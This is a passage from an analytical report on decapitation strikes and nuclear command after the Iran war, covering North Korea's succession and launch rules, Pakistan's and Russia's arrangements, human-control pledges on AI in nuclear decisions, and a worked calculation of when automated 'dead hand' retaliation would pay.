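The lack of a successor makes killing Kim both more effective at paralysing the state and more dangerous for whoever does it, because of the aftermath. An American president thinking about refugees and loose warheads would be deterred. A South Korean commander who believed that nuclear missiles were about to hit Seoul might care only about the paralysis. Kim could reduce the temptation to kill him by grooming an heir or delegating to his generals, but he would give up some of the protection that Ryu describes.

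### What he might do about it

38 North expects Kim to work on protecting himself and on making sure his forces can fight after losing their headquarters. It thinks he probably began revising his plans for both after Israel's killings of 2024 and 2025 and Maduro's capture, and that Khamenei's death only reinforced the need. This would continue earlier work, such as the training programme that Daily NK reported after Soleimani's death.

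Young is unsure that Kim would copy Iran's mosaic defence, because it would mean giving up total control of his military. He goes too far in claiming that North Korea's system assumes decapitation will never happen, since the 2022 law covers what to do if the command system is attacked. But he is right that there is a gap in the rules for who would govern afterwards, which are much harder to write than rules for launching missiles.

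The United States and Israel claimed that their aircraft destroyed hundreds of Iran's mobile launchers. North Korea also relies on mobile launchers, so 38 North expects it to build more of them, use more decoys and replace a few large bunkers with many small ones. It also thinks Kim may send his missiles into the field earlier in a crisis. The United States assembled forces for about a month before attacking Iran in February and also built up forces before the Caracas raid, so Kim has reason to treat any American build-up as a warning.

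This could be more dangerous than a change in who holds launch authority. If Kim expects an attack once American forces are in place, he will be tempted to act before they arrive. Even dispersing his missiles early could provoke the South Korean first strike he fears. Young also fears that the war will lower Kim's threshold for using nuclear weapons, and Moon expects North Korea to prepare more for pre-emptive strikes on American bases. If Kim plans to fire first, he has less need to arrange for retaliation after his death.

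None of these specialists predicts that Kim will hand the decision to a machine. The most enthusiastic proposal for automation comes from Han, who wants South Korea to link satellites, drones and artificial intelligence in a network that would recognise mobile launchers automatically and cut the time between finding and striking them to almost zero. The network might save Seoul from a nuclear attack, but it would also give Kim another reason to fear that his missiles would be destroyed before anyone could launch them.

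### Pyongyang's own words and actions

North Korea quickly condemned the attack on Iran, then said relatively little. Oh Gyeong-seob, of the Korea Institute for National Unification, told The Korea Times in March that North Korea was avoiding personal attacks on Trump because it still wanted room to negotiate. He expected it to keep repeating that any strike on its leaders would bring immediate nuclear retaliation. During the war, 38 North reported seeing no public comment from Pyongyang on what it was learning or how it might respond. Ryu suspects that even senior North Korean officials received only a brief report that Iran's spiritual leader had died in air strikes.

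Since then, Kim has mostly talked about nuclear weapons in terms of having more of them. In June he told a party meeting to expand the arsenal "with a goal of overtaking the world", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea vows to expand nuclear arsenal at key party meeting* (2026). On 9 July the party's Central Military Commission adopted measures to strengthen the nuclear forces "quantitatively and qualitatively" (AsiaOne's *North Korea decides on measures to expand nuclear forces, KCNA reports* (2026)). A larger arsenal makes some weapons more likely to survive a first strike, but somebody still has to order their use. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Kim also told the February congress to develop artificial intelligence for defence, but it does not connect this with nuclear command.

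The military commission met again on 29 August and discussed "structural reorganization plans" for defence. Xinhua's *DPRK ruling party convenes key military meeting* (2026) lists a new defence minister, a new head of the army's security bureau and several other changes, but does not mention nuclear command. A reorganisation described so vaguely could include it. Two months earlier, Kim had removed the head of the party department that supervises all other officials after only four months in the job. According to 38 North, the holder of that post is the country's real second-in-command. The dismissals suggest that Kim has not found people he would trust with his nuclear weapons for long.

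On 10 November, the government posted the constitution on its website, Naenara (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). The site had carried no constitution since March 2024. The new text matches the version Seoul obtained in the spring, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026).

The delay fits poorly with 38 North's suggestion in May that Article 89 was a message to foreign enemies. Kim kept the text from foreign readers for more than seven months, and the government that first made it public was presumably the one he would have wanted to frighten. Meanwhile, mistaken headlines described a more alarming threat than the one in the text. Publication in November makes the clause usable as a deterrent, but the whole constitution went online together, so it is hard to tell whether the nuclear clause influenced the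 decision to publish.

No further change to the constitution's nuclear clause or to the 2022 law had been reported by early December. The Assembly will meet again in late December to discuss the budget, laws and the work of government bodies, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea to convene parliamentary session in late December* (2026). If Kim wants to make the automatic strike a constitutional duty, as the newspapers said he had done in May, that session will be his next convenient opportunity.

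## How Russia, Pakistan and other nuclear states have responded

Attacks on two other nuclear-armed states, Pakistan and Russia, have come close to the people who run their arsenals. In May 2025 an Indian missile hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters, and since late 2024 bombs have killed several Russian generals in and around Moscow. Pakistan reorganised its nuclear command six months after the Indian strike. Russia already had Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders after its leaders are dead, and a former Russian president has reminded Americans of it.

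### The strike on Nur Khan

India attacked Pakistan in May 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them civilians, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. Late on 9 May, explosions hit Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, next to the capital. The base houses the tanker aircraft that refuel Pakistani fighters in flight, so India had an ordinary military reason to attack it. But the base is also a few kilometres from the Strategic Plans Division, which oversees about 170 nuclear warheads, according to The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper.

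An American familiar with Pakistan's nuclear programme told The New York Times that the country's deepest fear was the decapitation of its nuclear command authority. The Week's *Indian strike on Rawalpindi's Nur Khan air base alarmed US* (2025) and The Express Tribune both repeated the remark. The Express Tribune added that the strike on the base was "reportedly interpreted" as a possible signal that India intended such a decapitation, but did not make clear who had interpreted it that way. One American's view of Pakistani fears is weaker evidence than a statement from Islamabad would be.

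Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said publicly that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming BrahMos, an Indian cruise missile, carried a nuclear warhead, according to Outlook India's *Pakistan PM’s Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike*. He warned that a misjudgement could have started a nuclear war.

Sanaullah had an interest in making India sound reckless, and he was describing fear of a nuclear attack, which is not quite the same as fear of decapitation. The deadline was also less strict than it sounds, because officers who waited another minute would have learned from the explosion that the warhead was conventional. Waiting would have disabled Pakistan's deterrent only if one missile could have killed everyone able to order retaliation.

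Western media also reported that Indian bombs had fallen near Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is rumoured to store nuclear weapons. The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) notes that Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, then India's director general of air operations, strongly denied it. Even if he was right, Pakistan faced the difficulty Panda described in Korea, where an attack on an ordinary target might look like one on the leadership because the two are close together.

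The fighting stopped on 10 May. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls it a cliché to describe South Asia as the world's most likely "nuclear flashpoint", and argues that leaders on both sides were more restrained than Western coverage suggested. However, it accepts that India's responses to terrorism grew in intensity and scope over three crises between 2016 and 2025.

### Pakistan's new chain of command

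Pakistan's parliament passed the 27th Amendment to the constitution in four days that November. The Senate received and approved it on the 10th, the National Assembly passed a revised version on the 12th, and the president signed it on the 13th after a final Senate vote (Khan 2025, *Pakistan dispatch*).

The amendment made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well, putting him above the heads of the navy and air force. It abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, whose holder had managed the nuclear forces, and gave responsibility for them to a new Commander of the National Strategic Command. Since 2000 each service had kept its own strategic command, and the Strategic Plans Division had coordinated them. According to an essay in South Asian Voices, a website of the Stimson Center in Washington, the new commander unites the three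 commands and reports to Munir. The commander must be an army general, and the prime minister appoints him on Munir's recommendation.

Commentators disagree about how Pakistan's 27th Amendment affects a decision to launch. *How the 27th Amendment Shifts Pakistan Army's Military Control Over Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Indian news site The Wire, concludes that nuclear authority now rests entirely with Munir. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn wrote that control was moving away from the National Command Authority, a committee meant to give civilians a say. A commentary in Asia Times replies that the prime minister still chairs that committee and that nothing fundamental will change once parliament has updated the law governing it. The News' *Misreading the 27th* similarly accuses critics of mistaking a reorganisation for strategic recklessness.

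Part of this dispute is about the difference between controlling the weapons and deciding whether to use them. Munir commands the organisation that stores, guards and prepares them, but on paper the committee still decides on their use. In practice, civilians depend on the army for custody and communications, so they would struggle to order a launch without Munir and might struggle to prevent one. He is also hard to remove. *Pakistan Army*, a report from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), notes that parliament would need a two-thirds majority to dismiss him.

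An essay in South Asian Voices links the reform to the May war through the need for faster decisions and joint planning. The army, navy and air force had planned and bought weapons separately, which caused duplication and delay. The essay mentions neither Nur Khan nor decapitation. The Week discusses the strike and the amendment in the same article without claiming that one caused the other. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) gives a domestic explanation, that the change formalises a division of power between generals and politicians that has existed since 2018.

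The reform fits poorly with a fear of decapitation. A government with that fear would want several people in different places who could order retaliation. Pakistan has instead given more authority to one man, Munir, whose army headquarters is in Chaklala, the same part of Rawalpindi as Nur Khan. The new strategic commander could provide some protection if he worked elsewhere and had authority to act after Munir's death, but the published accounts do not establish either. Pakistan may have secret arrangements for devolution or pre-delegation, as the United States did for decades.

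The Army Rocket Force Command is more clearly a response to the May war. Pakistan created it afterward to fire conventional missiles deep into India, which lets Pakistan retaliate for an attack like the one on Nur Khan without using nuclear weapons. According to South Asian Voices, this should raise the threshold for nuclear use. But the rocket force and the nuclear forces both answer to Munir, so an Indian attack on the headquarters directing the rockets could also endanger the nuclear command.

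### Generals killed in Russia

Ukraine has come closer than any other country to a sustained campaign against the senior officers of a nuclear-armed state. On 17 December 2024, a bomb hidden in an electric scooter killed Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov, head of Russia's radiological, chemical and biological defence troops, outside a Moscow apartment building. Ukrainian officials said their security service was responsible. In 2025, car bombs killed two generals from Russia's General Staff, Yaroslav Moskalik in April and Fanil Sarvarov in December. Russia blamed Ukraine for both killings.

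None of the three staff officers killed could have ordered a nuclear launch, and the three officials who hold Russia's nuclear briefcases were unharmed. The killings were also months apart, so Russia had plenty of time to replace each officer, unlike Iran in June 2025.

The killings weaken the idea that a nuclear arsenal keeps a state's commanders safe. In early 2026, Admiral Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command, put Russia's arsenal at 4,600 weapons, according to Schneider, Sokolski and colleagues (2026) in *Defense Dossier*. That arsenal did not deter Ukraine, a neighbour with no nuclear weapons, from killing a general in Moscow. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival and had less to lose than a country at peace.

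Russia has also alleged attacks on President Putin. In May 2023 it described two drones that exploded over the Kremlin as an attempt to kill him, although he was not there. On 29 December 2025 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Ukraine had sent 91 drones towards Putin's residence in the Novgorod region. Ukraine denied both accusations, and American officials told reporters that the CIA had found no attempt on the residence. Lavrov used the second allegation to announce that Russia would reconsider its position in peace talks, but he did not announce any change to nuclear command.

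Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to an attack on state or military sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. Putin kept this condition when he revised the doctrine in November 2024, a month before Kirillov's death. The doctrine permits a nuclear strike in these circumstances, whereas the third clause of North Korea's 2022 law requires one.

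### Medvedev's remark and the state of Perimeter

Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy head of Russia's Security Council, mentioned the Dead Hand on 31 July 2025 during a quarrel with Donald Trump on social media. Trump had threatened Russia with sanctions over the war in Ukraine and dismissed the Russian and Indian economies as "dead". Medvedev advised Trump to remember his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous the Dead Hand could be. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's remarks were more than words. He did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered.

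The exchange is poor evidence of a Russian response to decapitation strikes, because it was about sanctions and Medvedev mentioned the Dead Hand as a play on Trump's word. Medvedev is known for nuclear threats and does not command Russia's forces. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, played the matter down a few days later and urged caution with nuclear rhetoric. Still, an American president publicly answered the remark with a military order, an effect the Soviet Union gave up by keeping Perimeter secret.

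The most useful public statements about whether Russia's Perimeter retaliation system works are years old. Viktor Yesin, a retired rocket forces general, warned in 2018 that it might become ineffective once the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Missiles based in Europe could reach Russia much faster than those based in America, and Perimeter can launch only the weapons that survive until its order arrives.

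Yesin worries more about whether Russia's missiles would survive an attack than about whether its leaders would. That concern would give Russia a reason to switch Perimeter on earlier in a crisis, or to launch before an attack landed. It is not publicly known whether Russia has changed the system in response, or what role Perimeter's duty crew now has.

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, argues that Russia has such a system and the United States does not because Russia's leaders don't trust their own people to fire, while American presidents can be fairly confident that crews will obey. This explanation fits Perimeter's command missiles, which can bypass the crews at the silos. It fits less well with Hoffman's account, in which three officers in a bunker make the choice, since the leadership evidently had to trust them.

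Russia is also automating the delivery of nuclear weapons. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead, and the American delegation to the United Nations complained that Russia tested it in autumn 2025. McGuire worries about accidents with such a weapon. Automating delivery does not automate the decision to launch, however. If launching Poseidon requires Putin's order, Russia could not use it to retaliate after his death unless someone else could give that order.

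### China, India and the states that rely on submarines

The available accounts of China and India do not attribute changes in nuclear command to fear of decapitation, but most were written to answer other questions. According to The Wire, the prime minister and a civilian-led authority control India's weapons, and India has enough protected forces to retaliate after a first strike. Schneider and colleagues cite Pentagon estimates that China had more than 600 operational weapons in 2024 and will have over 1,000 by 2030. A larger force is harder to destroy, but the estimates do not cover how China would order its use if its leaders died.

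British submarine commanders can take their time over retaliation because their vessels are so hard to find. But McGuire thinks AI will become so good at picking out faint signals that governments cannot count on hiding such large vessels over the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on President Biden's National Security Council, thinks such detection is not close but could eventually change how nuclear deterrence works.

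If McGuire is right, better sensors could put Britain under some of the time pressure that Kim faces now, whether or not anyone tries to kill a British prime minister.

### Promises to keep people in control

McGuire recalls suggesting in 2021 that the American government rule out AI in nuclear decisions, and says defence officials wondered why anyone would do such a thing. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States nevertheless promised to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France adopted their own versions later that year.

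The word "informing" makes the American promise unusually broad, since it covers telling a president what is happening as well as the order itself. The promise does not exclude AI from informing the president. The current head of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped analyse vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, who quoted the remark in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), fears that faster systems will erode human oversight of decisions and the plans behind them.

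McGuire takes the opposite view. He expects AI to improve early warning greatly and calls a ban on it throughout nuclear command "profoundly wrong", so long as a president makes the first decision to use nuclear weapons. Both positions are compatible with the pledge. A president who is fully in charge might still launch in error because software misidentified an attack.

Vaddi describes a harder case, in which a president approves a general plan for attacking an enemy's nuclear forces and autonomous weapons then choose when and where to strike. No American nuclear weapon works this way today, but the case raises the question of how many later decisions one human approval can cover. He reads Congress's insistence on "positive human actions" as requiring a person at each level, including a theatre commander who had received delegated authority. On that reading, the law would rule out letting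 a machine make these decisions, but not pre-delegation to a commander.

In November 2024 Xi Jinping joined Biden in affirming that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi, whose government had sought the statement for a couple of years, would not call it an agreement. The two governments had only put the same sentence in their accounts of one meeting, with no way to check whether either side complied.

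Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons. However, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) noted that no written statement released afterwards contained that commitment.

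### The vote at the United Nations

A year after the Biden-Xi statement, every nuclear-armed state declined to support a similar principle at the United Nations. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by Mexico that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

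The United States, Britain and France had already promised much of what the resolution demanded. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that they objected that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the text overlooked risks outside command systems and differences in how much nuclear states disclose.

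The Western objection had some support from states without nuclear weapons. Switzerland voted for the resolution but wished it had explained how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt's delegate, however, regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to seek consensus and that the nuclear states had still refused to support it, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

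North Korea has never welcomed outside rules, and its vote may express that dislike rather than a wish to automate retaliation. It also opposed a general resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, and another on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia also opposed both. Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that Washington had supported a similar general resolution the year before but now objected to global governance of the technology.

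The resolution is not legally binding and does not define "human control". Perimeter was designed in the 1970s and does not need AI in the modern sense, so a promise limited to AI would not affect it. The resolution's demand is wider and would cover older machinery, but Russia could reply that a crew in a bunker provides the human control. Kim could make a similar argument for a pre-set order, since he would have made the decision himself before he died.

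## Would automated retaliation protect a leader?

No public evidence shows that any nuclear-armed state has responded to the killings since 2020 by letting a machine decide when to launch, though a government might hide such a system or falsely claim to have one. Automation would probably make a leader safer only if his enemies believed the system would retaliate and it almost never made a mistake.

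### The case for a machine

People who outlive a murdered leader have little to gain by avenging him. If they launched nuclear weapons, they would probably lose cities that are still standing. An attacker can exploit their reluctance by promising them safety if they hold fire or by threatening to kill them next.

After a leader is killed, surviving officials might choose not to retaliate because they want to protect their families and cities, have been bribed or frightened, or hope to succeed the leader. A machine would have none of these reasons to hold back. If an enemy knows that the machine will fire whatever the survivors want, it can no longer avoid retaliation by killing the leader.

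Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expected automation to appeal most to states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. A country with a small, vulnerable arsenal may accept a higher risk of accidents, which a country confident in its ability to retaliate has little reason to do. They added that automation might also attract a regime that fears a coup, because it would let a few trusted people control all the weapons. Kim Jong Un's government fits both descriptions very well.

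The best-known proposal for such a system was meant for the United States, even though its arsenal is one of the most secure in the world. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argues that a president might not have time to confirm an attack, choose a response and send the order. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach America. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine's missile about 15, and an engineer quoted in the paper thought a hypersonic cruise missile might allow only six minutes. Under the proposal, the president would approve a set of responses in advance, and artificial intelligence would detect an attack, pick the response that fitted it and give the order.

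Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand, waits for nuclear explosions and for silence from the leadership, whereas the American system could fire while the president was alive and the enemy's missiles were still in the air. The American system therefore gives up the main advantage Yarynich claimed for Perimeter, that nobody had to act on a warning that might be false.

Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They also discussed building mobile missiles that could survive a first strike, striking first on warning of an attack, and putting Russia and China under the same time pressure in the hope of an arms control deal. They said their main concern was getting the problem of shrinking decision time recognised, whichever option the country chose.

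They also wrote that once the United States knew about Perimeter, it signaled through its nuclear doctrine that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. If true, this would be the best historical evidence that a dead hand protects leaders. But Moscow kept Perimeter secret for years, and Blair's account of it came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed, so it is hard to see when the system could have had this effect.

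O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that warning times had not shrunk as much as feared. Russia's new glide vehicle is slower over long distances than an ordinary ballistic missile, and Soviet submarines could have fired cruise missiles at Washington decades ago. He preferred to give the president more time and more ways to send an order, through mobile command posts and an Air Force One that could refuel in flight. American submarines could also carry letters of last resort, as British ones do. These are good answers for the United States but less useful to Kim, who has a smaller country to hide in and no submarines he can rely on.

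### Experiments on automated threats

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether people take a nuclear threat more seriously when a machine will carry it out. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

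In one version, Putin makes the final decision on whether to launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and said whether Britain should help cross it.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In the first round, they told participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence from the later rounds because a real system might have an override. Members of the public each read one version of the threat, while members of Parliament read both, in random order. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the MPs' answers in full.

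| Effect of automation | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing Russia's line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

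In the first round, 20% of those who read about the automated system strongly opposed crossing Russia's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide.

The MPs' answers are the most relevant, since politicians would make the decision, but also the strangest. MPs did not find the automated threat more believable, yet they were more willing to give in to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, because nobody can bargain with one. Or the MPs may have thought that backing down to a machine would be easier to explain to voters. The result could also be partly due to chance, since the sample included only 117 MPs.

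The experiment is an imperfect guide to decapitation. It compared the machine with Putin, alive and in charge. After a decapitation strike, the decision would otherwise fall to a group of shaken officers with good reasons not to fire, so a machine might add more to the threat than it did in the experiment. On the other hand, Schwartz and Horowitz told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, and a real enemy would rarely be so sure.

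### Getting an enemy to believe in it

Strategists compare nuclear threats to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver sees that he can no longer turn. But automation is mostly software, which an enemy cannot see. Horowitz and colleagues wrote that a state that automated its response but could not prove it would be like a driver who tears out the wheel but cannot throw it out of the window, leaving him unable to swerve and the other driver unaware of it.

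A leader would find it difficult to prove that retaliation was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that no state would share the system's code, in case an enemy found a weakness in it. Enemies also know that leaders hate giving up control and have a reason to bluff. A public announcement would help because the leader would be staking his reputation on it. Spies might also confirm the claim. An autocrat known to distrust his army might be easier to believe.

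Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a reasonable chance that the machine exists might be enough to make an enemy hesitate. This is probably right, but it weakens the case for building one, because a leader can get some of the benefit by claiming to have a machine, with no risk of it going wrong. However, a leader who is caught bluffing will find it harder to convince anyone later.

### What would set it off?

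A machine needs a measurable sign that an enemy has killed a leader before it can retaliate for his death. Perimeter's sensors would not provide one, because a conventional strike like the one that killed Khamenei produces no nuclear explosion for them to detect.

The designers would have to use other signs, all of which can have innocent causes. Seismometers near a bunker might pick up the impact of a Hyunmoo-5, but they would also pick up a quarry blast or a small earthquake, and their readings would not show whether Kim was inside. A dead telephone line could mean that headquarters has been destroyed, or that someone has cut a cable while digging. Too much traffic on the network was the most likely cause of the communications failure on the night Iran shot down flight 752. Kim could wear a device that transmitted his pulse, but it might lose its signal in a tunnel, and its data would not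 show whether a missile or a heart attack had killed him.

Reports of a leader's death are no more reliable. In April 2020 Kim missed a state event marking his grandfather's birthday. Daily NK then reported that he was recovering from heart surgery, and CNN quoted an anonymous American official who said he was in "grave danger". On 22 April a YouTube video claimed that he had died. O'Rourke (2020), in *There are no breaking news reports that Kim Jong Un has died*, found no evidence for the claim, and South Korean officials doubted the reports of surgery. A machine programmed to wait for several signs of Kim's death would have found them, although they may all have stemmed from his absence from the same event.

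It happened again in October 2026, when social media posts claimed that Kim had died of a cerebral haemorrhage. South Korea's intelligence service dismissed the claim, but the rumour ended only when Kim appeared in the Chinese border city of Dandong on 24 October (Yoo, 2026, *Kim Jong-un's death rumors*). An enemy could spread the next rumour to see how North Korea's forces react, or a third country could spread it to start a war.

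Waiting for official confirmation would avoid these false alarms, but confirmation of Khamenei's death took most of a day, and an attacker could destroy many launchers in that time.

Kim may also die of natural causes. Yoo notes that South Korean intelligence has pointed to his weight and risk of heart disease, and that his father and grandfather both reportedly died of heart trouble. There is no confirmed evidence that he is seriously ill now. But if he died suddenly, his family and generals might fight over the succession, and some of them might stop communicating. A machine programmed to treat his death and a silent headquarters as proof of an attack could then start a nuclear war even though no one had attacked.

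Requiring more signs before a launch would reduce these errors. The machine could wait for a large shock near the bunker, a dead communications line and an hour without any signal from Kim. But every extra condition gives an attacker another way to avoid retaliation, such as poisoning Kim, capturing him as the United States captured Maduro, or forging the signal that shows he is alive. O'Brien saw the same difficulty in the American proposal. It is unclear why a system cautious enough to ignore missing and misleading data would do the job better than people.

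A modern AI model could weigh the evidence more flexibly than Perimeter, which follows fixed rules. Horowitz and colleagues thought in 2019 that machine learning was too immature for nuclear operations. Models have improved a great deal since, but one of their objections applies however capable the model is. Nobody has ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state, so a system has no example to learn from, and the people who write its rules don't know exactly what the warning signs would be. The same problem applies to conventional strikes, because none has ever killed the leader of a nuclear-armed state.

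A model that can reason about unfamiliar situations may need fewer examples than earlier work assumed. But years of good performance in peacetime would not show how it would behave in war, when an enemy would be destroying its sensors and feeding it false data.

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to judge whether the United States was gaining enough of an advantage to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that agreed with what their leaders already believed, so the program's assessments made those leaders more afraid. A ruler who expects to be assassinated would probably build that expectation into an automated retaliation system.

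People also make mistakes, although they sometimes catch a machine's. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported with the highest confidence that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the odds that the attack was real were about even, and he correctly reported a malfunction. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles had the final say over firing and still shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted the automated system.

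A person is therefore a good safeguard only if he is willing to doubt the machine and has time to do so. Petrov was also deciding whether to report an attack, whereas someone ordered to fire when three lights come on has much less room for judgement.

Finally, the machine has to attack the right country. A missile that killed Kim might come from South Korea or from an American ship, and a list of targets drawn up in advance would probably include both South Korea and the United States. Even people make this kind of mistake, if Iranian officers following general instructions did attack Oman.

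### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how reliable the machine would have to be. All the numbers here are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

Let p be the yearly chance that an enemy tries to kill the leader if he has no machine. If that happens, he loses D and there is no nuclear war. The machine deters a share r of these strikes. Any strike that still takes place sets off a nuclear war, which costs him N. There is also a yearly chance f of a false trigger, which costs him N as well. Automation is worthwhile for him if:

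pD > [p(1 − r) + f]N

The left side is the loss he can expect each year without the machine, and the right side is the loss he can expect with it.

Suppose p is 2%, D is 1 and N is 5. N is larger than D because a nuclear war would also kill his family and destroy his state. Without the machine, his expected loss is 0.02 a year. Even a machine that never made a mistake would have to deter more than 80% of strikes to reduce that loss. If it deterred 90%, his expected loss from the remaining strikes would be 0.01 a year. False triggers would then have to add less than another 0.01, so the chance of one would have to stay below 0.2% a year, or once in 500 years.

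The table shows the highest chance of a false trigger that a leader would accept if they considered nuclear war five times as bad as decapitation, and if they considered the two equally bad.

| Share of strikes deterred (r) | N = 5 | N = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Automation never pays | 1% |
| 80% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 0.4% | 2% |

A ruler who cared only about himself might well consider a decapitation strike and an accidental nuclear war equally bad, since either would kill him. Automation would then benefit him even if it deterred only half of all strikes, as long as the chance of a false trigger stayed below 1% a year. Automated retaliation is therefore more attractive to leaders who care less about their country.

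A secret machine deters nobody, so r is zero. On these terms, it cannot be worth building unless the leader values revenge for its own sake. Zhang weighs that motive against deterrence.

It would be almost impossible to check that a machine met the 0.2% limit. Perimeter's roughly 40 years in service without a known false launch don't show that it does, because a system with a 2% yearly risk, ten times the limit, would have about a 45% chance of the same record. The record is even less informative because, by most accounts, the system is normally dormant.

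The limit on false triggers also depends on how much danger the leader is in. If the yearly chance of a strike were 0.5% instead of 2%, a machine that deterred 90% of strikes would have to keep false triggers below 0.05% a year, or one every 2,000 years. A leader who is already fairly safe should therefore not want such a machine.

Automation also has to be better than the alternatives. Suppose the leader authorises a few officers in advance to retaliate. An enemy might hope that they would lose their nerve, so this deters only 85% of strikes. But the officers can check what has happened, so the chance of a false trigger is 0.05% a year. The leader's expected loss is then 0.0175, slightly better than with no arrangement. A machine that deterred 90% of strikes would do better than the officers only if its chance of a false trigger was below 0.15% a year.

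In this example, five extra points of deterrence justify only 0.1 points of extra risk each year. The closest thing to real evidence for such an advantage is the nine-point shift in British MPs' willingness to fight for Estonia.

The calculation assumes the same risk every year, but the danger would be concentrated in crises. Because the acceptable risk of a false trigger rises with the risk of attack, it makes sense to switch the machine on only in a crisis, as the Soviet Union planned to do. But false alarms are also more likely then, and a leader could die before switching it on. Maduro and Khamenei both had reason to expect an attack but were still caught by surprise.

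It also assumes that an enemy who believes in the machine will either give up or carry out the same strike anyway. The enemy might instead attack the machine and the nuclear weapons first, or hack the system so that it cannot fire. Automation could then turn an attempt to kill a leader into a much bigger war.

The calculation also leaves out the risk that an officer with authority to launch uses that authority to threaten the leader, which would favour the machine. But it assumes that nobody would retaliate if the leader had made no arrangements. If an enemy already fears that some general would fire anyway, the machine adds less protection.

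Most importantly, the calculation counts only what the leader himself would lose, so an automated system could benefit Kim and still be terrible for everyone else. A false trigger could kill millions of people in Seoul and Pyongyang, but their deaths affect the result only as far as he cares about them.

### What the Iran war changes for Kim

American and South Korean policy is that any North Korean nuclear attack on the South will "result in the end of that regime". In *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, Bennett (2026) argues that this threat has worked well in the past but that the war in Iran has weakened it. On the first day of the war, the United States hit about 1,000 targets and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. They had unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were and killed many of them, yet Iran's system of government survived. Bennett thinks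 that intelligence on North Korea's leaders will almost certainly never be as good. He also notes that North Korea's 2022 law threatens an automatic nuclear launch.

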